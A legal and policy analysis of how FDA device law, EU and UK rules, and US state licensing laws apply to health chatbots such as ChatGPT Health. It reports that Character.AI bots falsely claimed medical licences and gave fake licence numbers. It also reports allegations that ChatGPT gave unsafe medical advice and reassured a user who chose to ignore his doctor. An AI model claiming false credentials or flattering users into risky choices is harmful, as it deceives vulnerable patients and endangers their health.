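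OpenAI's knowledge that people use ChatGPT for medical purposes could still have legal consequences. The FDA rule that protects companies with such knowledge covers only devices that the agency has already authorised or exempted from review, and only use by health care providers. ChatGPT has no authorisation as a medical device, and most people who ask it about symptoms are patients. In a footnote to the rule, the FDA said that its position does not extend to products that nobody may yet legally sell for any medical use.

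A regulator could use OpenAI's own figure of 230 million people a week asking about health as evidence. Congress seems to have expected such evidence to count, since a House report on the 1976 device law stated that officials may consider how people use a product when deciding whether it is a device.

It would still be only one piece of the relevant evidence the FDA weighs. None of the cases the FDA cited involved a product like ChatGPT, for which health is a small share of all use. People also look up symptoms in search engines and encyclopaedias, and the FDA has not treated those as devices.

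### The exclusions for wellness and decision support

In 2016 Congress narrowed the definition of a medical device through the 21st Century Cures Act. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Act excluded software such as electronic patient records and administrative tools for health care facilities. Two other exclusions matter more for chatbots.

One exclusion from medical device law covers software that encourages a healthy lifestyle, as long as this is unrelated to diagnosing, preventing or treating a disease. A chatbot that suggests low-salt recipes or plans a walking routine falls within it. But a single conversation can move outside the exclusion. Someone might ask for a breathing exercise to help them relax, and mention two messages later that their chest feels tight.

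The other covers clinical decision support, meaning software that helps a professional decide about a patient. To qualify, the software must make its recommendations to a health care professional who can independently review the basis for them. The reasoning is that a doctor can catch mistakes a patient usually can't. A consumer chatbot therefore doesn't qualify, however well it explains its recommendations, although a version sold to doctors might.

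The FDA revised its guidance on both exclusions on 6 January 2026, the day before OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health. Under the new wellness guidance, a non-invasive wearable can, for example, estimate blood pressure without device review if its maker presents the reading as wellness information and not as a way to diagnose or manage disease. The FDA had previously expected decision-support software to offer professionals several options. Under the new decision-support guidance, it no longer intends to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

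The Congressional Research Service describes these updates as a "somewhat deregulatory approach". They matter a great deal to makers of watches and hospital software, but neither excludes advice to a patient about a possible emergency from medical device regulation. If the FDA is leaving chatbots alone, that is an enforcement choice.

### "My chest has felt tight since this morning, do I need a hospital?"

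A person with a tight chest may ask whether the cause is a pulled muscle, a panic attack or a heart attack. Anyone who answers is doing triage, and a wrong answer could be fatal. Device law would treat a symptom app, an ordinary chatbot and ChatGPT Health differently, even if the person asked all three the same question.

| Evidence | Symptom app | General-purpose chatbot | ChatGPT Health |
|---|---|---|---|
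| Claims | Offers possible causes and advice on where to go | Offers help with anything; its terms warn against relying on it as professional advice | Offers support with health, "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" |
| Design | Fixed questions that lead to triage advice | Answers any question; its maker tests it on health conversations | Separate health space that can draw on medical records and test results |
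| Known use | Triage is the main purpose | Health is a small share of use, but a very large number of people | Nearly all users come with health questions |
| Wellness or decision-support exclusion | Does not apply | Does not apply to this question | Does not apply to this question |
| Likely status | A device, but the FDA may choose not to enforce the rules | Uncertain | Probably a device for this question, though nobody has tested it in court |

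The symptom app is the easiest to classify but, in practice, among the least regulated. Its maker built it to suggest causes and advise on urgency, which comes close to the legal definition of a device. But in 2013 the FDA announced enforcement discretion for such apps. An app that went further, for example by using a watch's heart trace to rule out a heart attack, would probably lose that protection.

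A general-purpose chatbot gives much the same advice, though it wasn't built to. OpenAI's best argument against regulating ChatGPT as a medical device is that it is a general tool, like a search engine, and that the user chose the subject. But when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it promoted the model as its best yet for health questions. That is a health claim, but a vague one that doesn't amount to offering triage.

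ChatGPT Health is harder to defend as a general tool. OpenAI gave it a name, a separate space and a connection to users' medical records, and had physicians review its answers during development. Under the FDA's rule, all of this is evidence of what the product is for. The only strong evidence on the other side is OpenAI's statement that the product is not for diagnosis or treatment, and American courts have often rejected such statements from sellers when the rest of the evidence contradicts them.

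Device law applies to each function of a product separately, so the FDA could regulate ChatGPT Health's advice on chest pain without regulating its help with preparing for an appointment.

### Are health chatbots already devices?

Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested whether chatbots' answers resemble those of a medical device. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3 the FDA's criteria for decision support that is not a device, told them to stay within those criteria, and asked for help with preventive care and with emergencies. The final answers on preventive care met the criteria. In the emergencies, all of GPT-4's answers and 52% of Llama 3's were device-like, for example because they gave a specific diagnosis or treatment.

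Both models are now old, and the FDA has since relaxed the guidance the team used. The study still shows that an instruction in a prompt did not reliably stop a chatbot from giving device-like answers. It can't show that the chatbots are devices, because that depends on their makers' intent as well as their output. But a company that knows its product regularly gives such answers and doesn't change it will find it harder to argue that they are accidental.

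In 2026 Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, which studies health law, argued that health chatbots are already medical devices. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued the opposite in December 2025. Much of the disagreement is about how much weight to give what a company says about its product.

ChatGPT Health looks like a medical device if its design and actual use count for as much as the FDA says, but not if the company's claims about it should come first. There are reasons to put claims first, since companies can easily control what they claim and courts can easily identify it. A test based on use could turn almost any popular source of information into a medical device once enough sick people relied on it. Companies might respond to such a test by refusing to discuss health at all.

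The First Amendment adds to this uncertainty. The FDA holds that using a company's speech as evidence of its intentions does not restrict speech, and courts have generally agreed. That reasoning works well for a pill or a pair of gloves, where the words are evidence about a separate product. But a chatbot's product is the words themselves, so courts may view a requirement to get permission for them differently.

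The case for treating ChatGPT Health's triage advice as a device function is stronger than the case against it. For the ordinary chatbot, the case for device status rests mostly on how people use it, and a court could reasonably rule either way.

A court may never have to decide whether medical device law covers a general-purpose chatbot. In *Heckler v. Chaney*, a 1985 case about drugs used in executions, the Supreme Court held that judges generally can't review the FDA's decision not to enforce the law. Private citizens can't sue to enforce the device rules either. So the question will probably stay open until the FDA acts against a company or Congress rewrites the definition of a device.

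### The FDA's discussion paper

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, has held two meetings on generative AI devices. The first, in November 2024, covered such devices in general. The second, in November 2025, covered mental health, where FDA staff had seen growing demand for "AI therapists", some of which work without any health professional's oversight. At the second meeting, members considered a hypothetical chatbot that a doctor prescribes to adults with depression, and then how the risks would change if it were available without a prescription or used by children. The discussion largely left out general-purpose chatbots, which many people already turn to with their worries.

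On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The paper's introductory web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, describes it as neither guidance nor a change of policy. The agency also left open whether its ideas would need new legal powers.

The paper scores each function's risk on two scales. The first runs from giving information, to directing the user to act, to acting by itself under a clinician's supervision, to acting with no supervision. The second measures how serious the consequences would be if the output were wrong. A score predicting someone's future risk of heart disease is an example of giving information, MedTech Dive reported. Software that prescribes antibiotics for strep throat acts by itself, but may carry a lower risk than software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

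The question about the tight chest closely resembles an example in the FDA's discussion paper. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), advice on whether to go to an emergency department with chest pain ranks high on risk, even though the software only provides information, while advice to put hydrocortisone on poison ivy ranks low. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make directive advice less directive. A function for patients may also rank higher on risk than the same function for doctors, because patients can't check the output.

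The FDA would also look at whole conversations, since a chat that begins with general information can drift into telling someone what to do. It would count over-triage as an error as well as under-triage, so a chatbot could not pass by sending everyone to hospital. ChatGPT Health would therefore be faulted for its tendency to over-triage people who could have stayed at home, as well as for the emergencies it missed.

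Eglovitch (2026) reported in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* that the FDA's usual method of testing software on a representative sample of inputs and outputs may not be practical for generative AI. The proposed competency assessment is instead modelled on medical training, in which examiners test a sample of skills and doctors then practise under supervision.

The paper adapts this idea in two stages. In the benchmarking stage, the maker would run large numbers of test cases through the product, covering up to ten areas chosen to suit its use and risk. Several of these match weaknesses that researchers have already found in chatbots:

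- recognising an emergency as a conversation develops, and not reassuring the patient too readily
- gathering information and asking follow-up questions before reaching a conclusion
- communicating so that people with different levels of health knowledge understand
- giving consistent answers when someone repeats or rewords a question

In the clinical confirmation stage, the maker would check that good benchmark results carry over to real use. The options range from running old patient data through the product to a prospective study, possibly a randomised trial, though not every product would need a prospective study. In between are conversations with actors trained to play patients, clinician review of real cases, and "shadow" use, where the product gives answers that nobody acts on.

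The maker would have to test the final product as people will use it, not just the underlying model. This matters because Pu and colleagues found that the same model can behave differently through the API than on the website.

The methods in the middle of the range are less convincing for a product aimed at the public. An actor who has learned a script knows which symptoms matter, whereas many of the Oxford participants left out important ones and then overlooked the chatbot's best suggestion. Clinicians reviewing transcripts can judge the advice but can't see whether the patient followed it. For advice on whether to go to hospital, a study that records what members of the public decide to do would be much more informative.

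The paper would also allow a language model to grade the answers, if it is independent of both the product's maker and the developer of its underlying model. That would make testing much cheaper, but independence doesn't guarantee accurate grading. The language models that graded answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues seemed stricter than the physician who checked a sample.

Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, an analysis on a blog about FDA law, points out that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially new names for checks that device makers already carry out. Lenz finds a bigger gap in design requirements, which makers use to derive their pass marks. The FDA does not discuss how to write these requirements for software whose output varies and may keep changing.

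**Monitoring after sale.** The agency asks whether it should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a product in return for closer monitoring once it is on sale. The maker might periodically repeat the original benchmarks, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for declining performance.

Device rules assume that a product stays largely the same after review, and a maker often has to apply again when it changes the product. That fits poorly with a chatbot that changes every few months. Since 2022 Congress has let makers submit a "predetermined change control plan", which describes the changes they expect to make and how they will test each one. Such a plan suits a known model with scheduled updates better than a chatbot whose maker may replace the whole model.

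Innolitics, which sells testing services to device makers, strongly supports the exchange, arguing that a study before launch captures only one version of the product. Lenz is more doubtful, writing that the FDA has offered similar exchanges before and, in her experience, has been reluctant to go through with them. She also thinks some of the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers.

Reviewing a random sample of conversations is also a weak way to find rare mistakes. If one health conversation in 200 concerned an emergency and the chatbot missed one emergency in ten, clinicians who read 10,000 health conversations would see about 50 emergencies and 5 misses. If an update then doubled the rate of misses, the next 10,000 would contain about 10, a difference that could easily be chance. Reviewers would do better to search for and read conversations about chest pain, breathing trouble and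 similar symptoms. Even then, somebody would have to follow up to learn what happened to the patient.

The FDA gave the main reason for caution in 2021, when it noted that Congress had required review before sale partly because relying only on remedies afterwards does not stop unsafe products from harming people. If companies can provide evidence after sale instead of before, some patients will use a product while its maker is still finding out how well it works. The FDA is already trying a similar approach on a small scale through its TEMPO pilot.

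*FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), an alert from the law firm Hall Render, notes that many health apps run on a foundation model that another company built, often without health care in mind. An app's maker may know little about how the model was trained or when it will change.

The FDA's idea is a voluntary "master file", in which a developer like OpenAI would give the agency confidential information about its model, including its architecture, training data sources, known failures on health questions and commitments to announce updates. With the developer's permission, an app's maker could then refer to the file in its own application to the FDA. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), filing would not authorise the model for any use, and each app's maker would still have to show that its product is safe and effective.

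The agency concedes that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" this information. A master file would also do little about ChatGPT itself. It would help a company seeking approval for an app built on OpenAI's model, but ChatGPT, which is far more popular, would not need a file as long as nobody treats it as a device.

The FDA's discussion paper does not address whether a given chatbot function is a device. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), another law firm's alert, calls this a "threshold issue" for developers. The FDA's paper acknowledges that health care now uses generative AI for many purposes, "some or all of which may not be functions" the agency oversees, but does not specify which. Its chest pain example shows how risky the FDA would consider such advice if it came from a device, but not whether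 a chatbot giving that advice is a device.

Covington also notes that it is unclear how the risk scales relate to the three existing device classes, and that formal policy could be months or years away. After a similar paper on AI in 2019, the FDA took years to issue its main guidance, and in the meantime companies learned its policy from individual decisions. One product to watch is RecovryAI's patient-facing generative AI application, to which the agency gave a breakthrough designation in March 2026. But RecovryAI went to the FDA voluntarily, which the makers of general-purpose chatbots have had no reason to do.

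### What the comments asked for

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The comment period closed on 19 October 2026.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) shows what many businesses want, since the Chamber's members include device manufacturers, health systems and developers of foundation models. The Chamber supports the two scales in principle, but asks the FDA to decide whether a function is a device before assessing its risk, and not to treat the use of generative AI as decisive. The first request would at least force the agency to answer the question it avoided, although the Chamber presumably hopes the FDA will often decide that a function is not a device.

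It also calls for objective criteria, with worked examples, for placing a function on each scale. Without them, it argues, companies could describe similar products differently or design around a category boundary instead of reducing the risk. Like the FDA, it would count unnecessary referrals as well as missed emergencies.

The Chamber disagrees with the FDA on two points that matter for chatbots. It objects to assessing an AI system's general "competency" and would rather test specific tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care. This is sensible, because a good average score could hide poor triage. The Chamber also opposes presuming that a function is riskier because patients use it. It argues that a tool that gathers information for a future appointment differs greatly from one that recommends changing a medicine immediately.

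That distinction is sound, but the Chamber's argument relies on safeguards between the output and the decision, such as a qualified human reviewer. Someone at home asking a chatbot about a tight chest has no reviewer. The patient's inability to check the answer is then a source of risk, and the FDA is right to take it into account.

### Britain

Britain's device regulator, the MHRA, addressed chatbots earlier and more directly than the FDA. In March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, it said that a general-purpose language model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer does not claim it can be used for a medical purpose, but that a model built, adapted or directed specifically towards medical purposes probably is one.

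This gives companies a clear answer but also a simple way to stay outside the law. Under the MHRA's approach, the ordinary chatbot's advice about a tight chest falls outside device law as long as its maker is careful about what it claims the chatbot is for. ChatGPT Health looks more like a model directed towards medical purposes. OpenAI did not offer it in Britain at launch, so the MHRA had no immediate need to decide whether it was a medical device.

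The MHRA has since accepted that its rules need review. In September 2025 it set up a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which includes clinicians, patient representatives and technology companies, to advise on a new framework in 2026. The commission asked the public for evidence over the winter. Its remit is AI in health care, which could mean mostly tools that the NHS buys. The 2023 statement leaves a gap where people use general-purpose chatbots at home, and the new framework would have to cover that use explicitly to close it.

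A stricter risk class would not be enough, because the MHRA has no basis for questioning a company about a chatbot that is not a device. It could question Babylon because the company's checker was registered as a device, though in the lowest class.

### The European Union

EU law defines "intended purpose" more narrowly than American law defines "intended use". It is the use that the manufacturer gives on the label, in the instructions, in promotional material or in its clinical evaluation. The definition does not mention how customers actually use the product. The preamble to the EU's device regulation adds that general-purpose software is not a medical device, even when used in a health care setting.

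The EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach under the previous law. In the 2012 case *Brain Products*, one company tried to stop another from selling a system that records the brain's electrical activity, because the system lacked the mark required of medical devices. The manufacturer had not designed it for medical use, and the court held that a product like this is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose. An American regulator could have looked at who bought the system and what they did with it.

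A chatbot that falls under EU device law faces stricter rules than it would in the United States. Diagnostic software is at least Class IIa, and moves up to Class IIb or III if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. A product that claims to tell people whether their chest pain is an emergency could therefore be in one of the two highest classes, which gives a company a strong reason not to make that claim.

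The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, may not fill the gap because it also relies on intended purpose. It imposes its heaviest duties, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, on "high-risk" systems. AI software that is a medical device is high-risk if device law requires an independent body to assess it. This part of the AI Act therefore doesn't apply to a chatbot that falls outside device law. The Act separately lists triage systems for emergency health care as high-risk, but only if the provider intends them for that use.

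A company that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose becomes responsible for meeting these duties. That would cover a start-up that turned a general model into a triage service. But a user who asks the original chatbot about a tight chest has not changed its purpose in the legal sense.

The timetable depends on the type of duty:

| AI Act duties | Date in the 2024 law | Commission's proposal of November 2025 |
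|---|---|---|
| Developers of general-purpose models | August 2025, with Commission enforcement from August 2026 | No delay |
| Listed high-risk uses, including emergency triage systems | August 2026 | December 2027 at the latest |
| AI in regulated products, including medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 at the latest |

On either set of dates, the high-risk duties do not yet bind makers of medical devices that use AI.

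The rules for general-purpose models do apply to companies like OpenAI, whatever their chatbots' intended purpose. Developers must document their models, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy on copyright. Those with the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", which by definition can include harm to public health across the EU. Bad medical advice to millions of people could arguably qualify. But the code of practice that the Commission endorsed in 2025 names four risks that developers must always assess: loss of control over AI, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Bad medical advice is not among them, so a developer would have to identify that risk itself, or the Commission would have to press it to do so.

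## Can licensing laws for doctors and therapists reach a chatbot?

In the United States, the FDA regulates medical products and the states decide who may practise medicine or therapy. A state licensing board can act against anyone who practises without a licence, so it can avoid the question of intended use that makes device law hard to apply to ChatGPT. Becker (2026) notes in *States Confront Oversight Of Medical Chatbots While FDA Stands Down* that the states are now leading enforcement against health chatbots.

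### What counts as practising medicine?

Legal definitions of medicine are broad. Pennsylvania defines it as the art and science that aims at "the cure of diseases and the preservation of the health of man", with an exception for healing by prayer. Read literally, that would cover a neighbour who recommends honey for a cough. According to the law firm Cooley, people without a licence in the state may not practise medicine, purport to practise it, use a title that implies authority to practise, or claim that authority in some other way. The last three prohibitions can apply to someone who makes such claims but never treats anybody.

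Illinois defines therapy as services that diagnose, treat or improve a person's mental or behavioural health. It leaves out religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials that do not claim to be therapy.

Licensing laws assume that the practitioner is a person. In Pennsylvania, "no person other than a medical doctor" may practise medicine, but software is not a person and has no licence to lose. A state therefore has to hold someone else responsible, most obviously the company behind the chatbot, which the law treats as a person for many purposes. Many states also bar ordinary corporations from practising medicine, and Becker suggests that those rules may apply too.

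A company that practises medicine through a chatbot could also be selling a medical device. For this reason, the law professor Chris Robertson argues in Payne (2026), *Health Chatbot Disputes Spark Questions Of Oversight*, that it is a mistake to treat medical licensing law and medical device law as alternatives.

### Laws against posing as a professional

California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, bars companies that develop or deploy AI from using titles, letters or phrases that imply a licensed person is providing the care or advice. The ban covers both advertising and the system's replies. The boards that license health professionals enforce the law, and each use of a banned term is a separate violation.

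Delaware has since passed a similar law. Cooley reports that it prohibits a "nonhuman entity", including an AI agent, from using titles such as "doctor" or "registered nurse", obtaining a licence, or practising medicine in the state. Because the law applies to nonhuman entities, a court would not have to decide whether a rule about persons covers software, but it would still have to decide which replies count as practising medicine.

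### Limits on AI therapy

*U.S. legal risks for use of chatbots in health care*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists California, Illinois, Nevada and Utah as states that restrict or prohibit unlicensed mental health services. The laws that Illinois, Nevada and Utah passed in 2025 differ considerably from one another.

Illinois has the strictest law on AI therapy. It bars anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The professional may use AI for scheduling and notes, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions or hold therapeutic conversations with clients. Fines can reach $10,000 per violation. Using Limbic's AI therapy agent, one of the tools in the FDA's TEMPO pilot, to treat people in Illinois would probably violate this law.

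Nevada prohibits AI companies from claiming that their systems can provide professional mental health care and from offering a system programmed specifically to do what a therapist does. The maximum fine is $15,000.

Utah allows mental health chatbots but regulates them. Its law covers generative chatbots that their makers present, or that a reasonable person would see, as providing therapy or treating a mental health condition. These chatbots must disclose that they are AI, and their makers may not sell users' health information or use what people type to target advertising at them. A company that writes a detailed safety policy, files it with the state and follows it has a defence if regulators accuse it of unlicensed practice.

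These laws may not apply when someone talks to ChatGPT about a divorce. Nevada's and Utah's laws probably don't cover ChatGPT, because OpenAI does not advertise it as a therapist. Illinois's law might, if a court decided that a long conversation about someone's depression was therapy.

### Pennsylvania's case against Character.AI

Pennsylvania has no law on AI in health care, so its medical board is using the ordinary ban on unlicensed practice. On 1 May 2026 it sued Character Technologies, whose platform, Character.AI, lets people create chatbot characters for others to talk to. The company's more than 20 million monthly users have created over 18 million characters.

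The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes how a state investigator opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." It reports that users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times by mid-April.

The investigator wrote that he felt sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. Emilie, the character, mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could assess if medication would help, it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It claimed to have trained at Imperial College London and to be registered in Britain. When he asked about Pennsylvania, it claimed to be licensed there too and gave an invalid licence number.

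The board wants a court order to stop this conduct. Pennsylvania law allows a court to stop unlicensed practice without proof that it injured a particular person. That is a major advantage over a malpractice suit, which requires that someone has already been harmed.

Character Technologies replied that its characters are fictional and that every chat carries a prominent disclaimer. The defence has some force, since actors aren't prosecuted for playing surgeons, but it is weaker when a character asks users about their own symptoms. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) thinks regulators may look past standard warnings to what the user experienced, particularly when the system claims a licence. Cooley adds that a disclaimer can count against a company as evidence that it knew the law.

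Randi Seigel, a lawyer at Manatt, told Payne that the case is novel because a user created the character, which raises the question of how closely the developer must police its users. Character Technologies could also argue that the user who wrote "Doctor of psychiatry" made the false claim. But the user's description contained no licence number, and the company's own model produced one.

The suit did not end the practice. *Multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors* (White, 2026) reported on 10 June that five role-playing bots had claimed to be doctors and given fake Pennsylvania licence numbers when prompted.

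Governor Josh Shapiro's administration says the state has also set up a 12-member task force on AI and unlicensed practice, with a form, a hotline and an email address for complaints. Unlike most patients, people who complain about a chatbot have a transcript of the whole consultation.

### Kentucky's case

Kentucky's attorney general had sued the same company and its two founders on 8 January. The *Complaint* is mainly about children. It alleges that the company marketed the platform as safe while exposing children to sexual content and material on self-harm, and that characters labelled "psychologists", "therapists" and "doctors" gave minors mental health advice without any professional degree.

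None of the five counts in Kentucky's lawsuit against Character.AI is for unlicensed practice, according to Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026). The state relies mostly on consumer protection and data law, and seeks $2,000 for each wilful violation. It therefore does not have to prove that software can practise medicine, and can treat the label "therapist" as another misleading statement about the product. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* presents the complaint as a model for other states.

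No court seems to have ruled on either state's claims. Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October. Bankruptcy pauses most lawsuits against a company, but it generally does not stop a state from enforcing its laws. The state does have to wait with other creditors for any money.

Two days after the filing, 40 attorneys general asked for protections for children and consumers in any sale of the business. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) again mentions characters that present themselves as psychologists, therapists and doctors. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* reports that by November the group had grown to 41 states and the District of Columbia, including Pennsylvania and Kentucky. In early December, Character.AI announced that a buyer had won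 its platform at auction, subject to court approval, and that the service would keep running. If the court approves the sale, an order against the old company would be of little use unless it also bound the new owner.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

The claims against OpenAI raise a harder question, because they concern the advice itself rather than a false claim to be a doctor. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* reported in October 2026 on a suit by David Rosenthal of Washington state. Rosenthal alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medications, told him what doses to take and reassured him when he decided to ignore his doctor. He was hospitalised with mental health problems soon after he began consulting the chatbot. He argues that OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco, broke California law.

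Scott Winters made a similar claim of unlicensed practice in July, one of eight claims in his complaint. According to Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), Winters had been diagnosed with irritable bowel syndrome and uploaded his X-rays and laboratory results to ChatGPT. The chatbot diagnosed dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as heart rate, and wrote him a personal recovery plan. He came to believe that seeing a doctor was unnecessary and might even kill him. ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* recounts that in July 2025 he had a massive blood clot in the lung, which his doctors attributed to long immobility from following the chatbot's advice.

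Two wrongful-death suits use the same theory. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* describes one about recreational drugs, and Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes one about a schedule for coming off anti-seizure medication.

These are allegations, and no court seems to have decided whether ChatGPT can practise medicine. They fit the legal idea of practice better than Emilie's conversation did, because Winters describes a diagnosis and a treatment plan based on his own records, which is what a doctor provides. Emilie claimed a licence but had only offered an assessment. But licensing laws mainly give powers to boards and prosecutors, so a private plaintiff usually has to raise unlicensed practice through another kind of claim. The overdose suit does this with a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law,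 which can treat a breach of another statute as an unfair business practice.

### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah has used its power over medical practice to let AI perform some medical tasks. In January 2026 the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy began a pilot in which a chatbot made by Doctronic evaluates patients and renews prescriptions for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure and diabetes. The state runs the pilot through a regulatory sandbox, which lets the office suspend particular state rules for a company for a limited time.

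The pilot covers about 190 drugs, and the chatbot can only renew existing prescriptions. In the first phase, a doctor has to oversee the renewals. The office hopes fewer people will stop taking their medicine, and calculates that renewals make up about 80% of medication activity. One lawyer told Payne that the pilot could also help rural patients who live far from a doctor.

In April the state's medical licensing board asked the office to stop the pilot immediately. The board complained that nobody had consulted it beforehand, and argued that every refill "requires reassessment and clinical decision-making" to adjust doses and catch side effects or new drug interactions. The office refused, saying that it had consulted doctors and that a doctor was overseeing the first phase.

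The board's medical point is sound, since a blood pressure tablet that was safe last year may be dangerous for someone whose kidneys have since failed. But the chatbot could ask about kidney problems, and a busy doctor's surgery may renew the same prescription without speaking to the patient. Doctors also have a financial interest in keeping the work, much as lawyers did when Illinois banned corporations from providing legal services.

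Results could show who is right, but neither the state nor Doctronic seems to have published any. The most useful figures would be how often the supervising doctor overruled the chatbot, and how often patients came to harm compared with similar patients whose own doctors renewed their prescriptions.

The pilot also has a legal weakness. Zach Boyd, who runs it for the state, told Payne that the sandbox has no effect on federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, thinks it very likely that Utah and Doctronic were not complying with federal device law. But according to another lawyer Payne interviewed, the FDA has declined to comment, saying the programme is outside its purview. The FDA has therefore left the matter to Utah, which has suspended its own rule, so patients depend largely on the terms the state agreed with the company.

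A prescription renewal, like UpDoc's insulin instructions, is a narrow task that outsiders can check. Because the law reserved the task for doctors, Doctronic had to ask Utah for permission, and the state could set conditions. Utah has made a similar agreement with ElizaChat, a mental health app. The makers of general-purpose chatbots have not needed such an agreement to answer questions about medicines.

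The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards that license American doctors, announced a workgroup on AI in May 2026. The workgroup will draft recommendations and model guidelines for regulating AI tools "used in the practice of medicine", according to Cooley. Model guidelines are not binding until a state adopts them. The wording could also limit the workgroup to tools that doctors use. Its work would be more useful if it also considered when a chatbot that people use at home is practising medicine.

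### What if the chatbot says it is not a doctor?

Suppose a chatbot tells the man with the sudden headache, "I'm an AI, not a doctor, but this sounds like a migraine, so lie down in a dark room." This advice is as dangerous as it would be from a bot with a fake licence number. The table shows how each law would probably treat this reply or a similar one about mental health.

| Law | What it restricts | Would the reply break it? |
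|---|---|---|
| California, AB 489 | Words implying that a licensed person is giving the advice | Probably not |
| Delaware | Professional titles for AI; practice of medicine by AI | Only if it counts as practising medicine |
| Illinois | Therapy that no licensed professional conducts | Only if the conversation counts as therapy |
| Nevada | Claims that AI can provide mental health care; AI built to provide it | Probably not, for a general-purpose chatbot |
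| Utah | Mental health chatbots that hide that they are AI or misuse users' data | Probably not |
| Pennsylvania, Medical Practice Act | Practising medicine without a licence, or claiming to be authorised | Only if it counts as practising medicine |

Rules against chatbots posing as licensed professionals are still worth having. Some people will trust a claimed licence, and an investigator can find a breach with only an account and a few questions. Companies can also comply easily, by blocking replies that claim a licence. But even perfect enforcement of AB 489 would not have prevented the failures in the Oxford trial and the ChatGPT Health test, because they did not depend on a chatbot pretending to be a doctor.

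British law depends even more on how advisers present themselves. Pretending to be a registered doctor is an offence, but in general anyone may give medical advice. A false claim to be on the British register, like Emilie's, is close to what that offence covers, but the reply about the migraine is not.

Ordinary unlicensed-practice law could reach the advice, but it would discourage companies from letting a chatbot ask about symptoms. The law firm Cooley advises companies to keep to education and general wellness, because regulators will treat a chatbot that offers stress-management tips differently from one that asks about symptoms and suggests a diagnosis. Yet Google's SymptomAI chatbot was more accurate in the versions that interviewed the user. A company that avoided follow-up questions to lower its legal risk would probably give worse advice.

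Licensing boards also have little way to formally recognize a good chatbot. No state offers general-purpose chatbots anything like a doctor's qualifying exams, and Delaware has ruled out licensing them. The FDA's proposed competency assessment is closer to such an exam than anything the boards have produced.

### Free speech

State licensing laws could face the same First Amendment challenge as device law. That challenge is weakest against bans on posing as a licensed clinician, because the Constitution doesn't protect fraud or misleading advertising. A company like Character Technologies would have to persuade a court that its chatbot doctors are fiction.

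Laws that restrict the advice itself are more vulnerable to free-speech challenges. In 2018 the Supreme Court refused to treat professional speech as a separate, less protected category, though it accepted that states may regulate professional conduct even when that incidentally limits speech. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, has since upheld New Jersey's rule that out-of-state doctors need a local licence to treat patients there by video or phone. Law360's *3rd Circ. Says History Backs NJ Telehealth License Rule* reports that the court saw the rule as part of a centuries-old tradition and did not apply the strictest free-speech test.

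That ruling helps the states, but it concerned doctors, who can apply for the licence. Because a chatbot can't apply, a court might see the same requirement as a complete ban. States could answer that the company is free to hire licensed people to supervise the chatbot, as Utah required at first.

Judges have also not settled whether a chatbot's output is speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that it was, at an early stage of a wrongful-death case against Character Technologies. Even if chatbots have no right to speak, their users may have a right to receive information, an argument Green and Farahany made about genetic tests.

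### Federal moves to override state laws

President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that calls for "a minimally burdensome national policy framework for AI". An executive order can't by itself override state laws that hold back AI, though according to Payne, Trump presented this one as doing so. Cooley confirms that existing state laws remain in force. The order directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, the Commerce Department to review "onerous" ones, and the White House to propose legislation that would override those that conflict with the order's policy.

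Congress has not passed a law blocking states from enforcing their own AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a ten-year ban on such enforcement. The law firm Hogan Lovells mentions a federal bill that would instead address chatbots that appear to provide any kind of professional service.

Laws written for AI, such as those in California, Delaware and Illinois, are the easiest for Congress to override. Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act doesn't mention AI and applies equally to human impostors, so Congress would probably have to exempt AI companies from ordinary licensing law to stop a suit like the one over Emilie.

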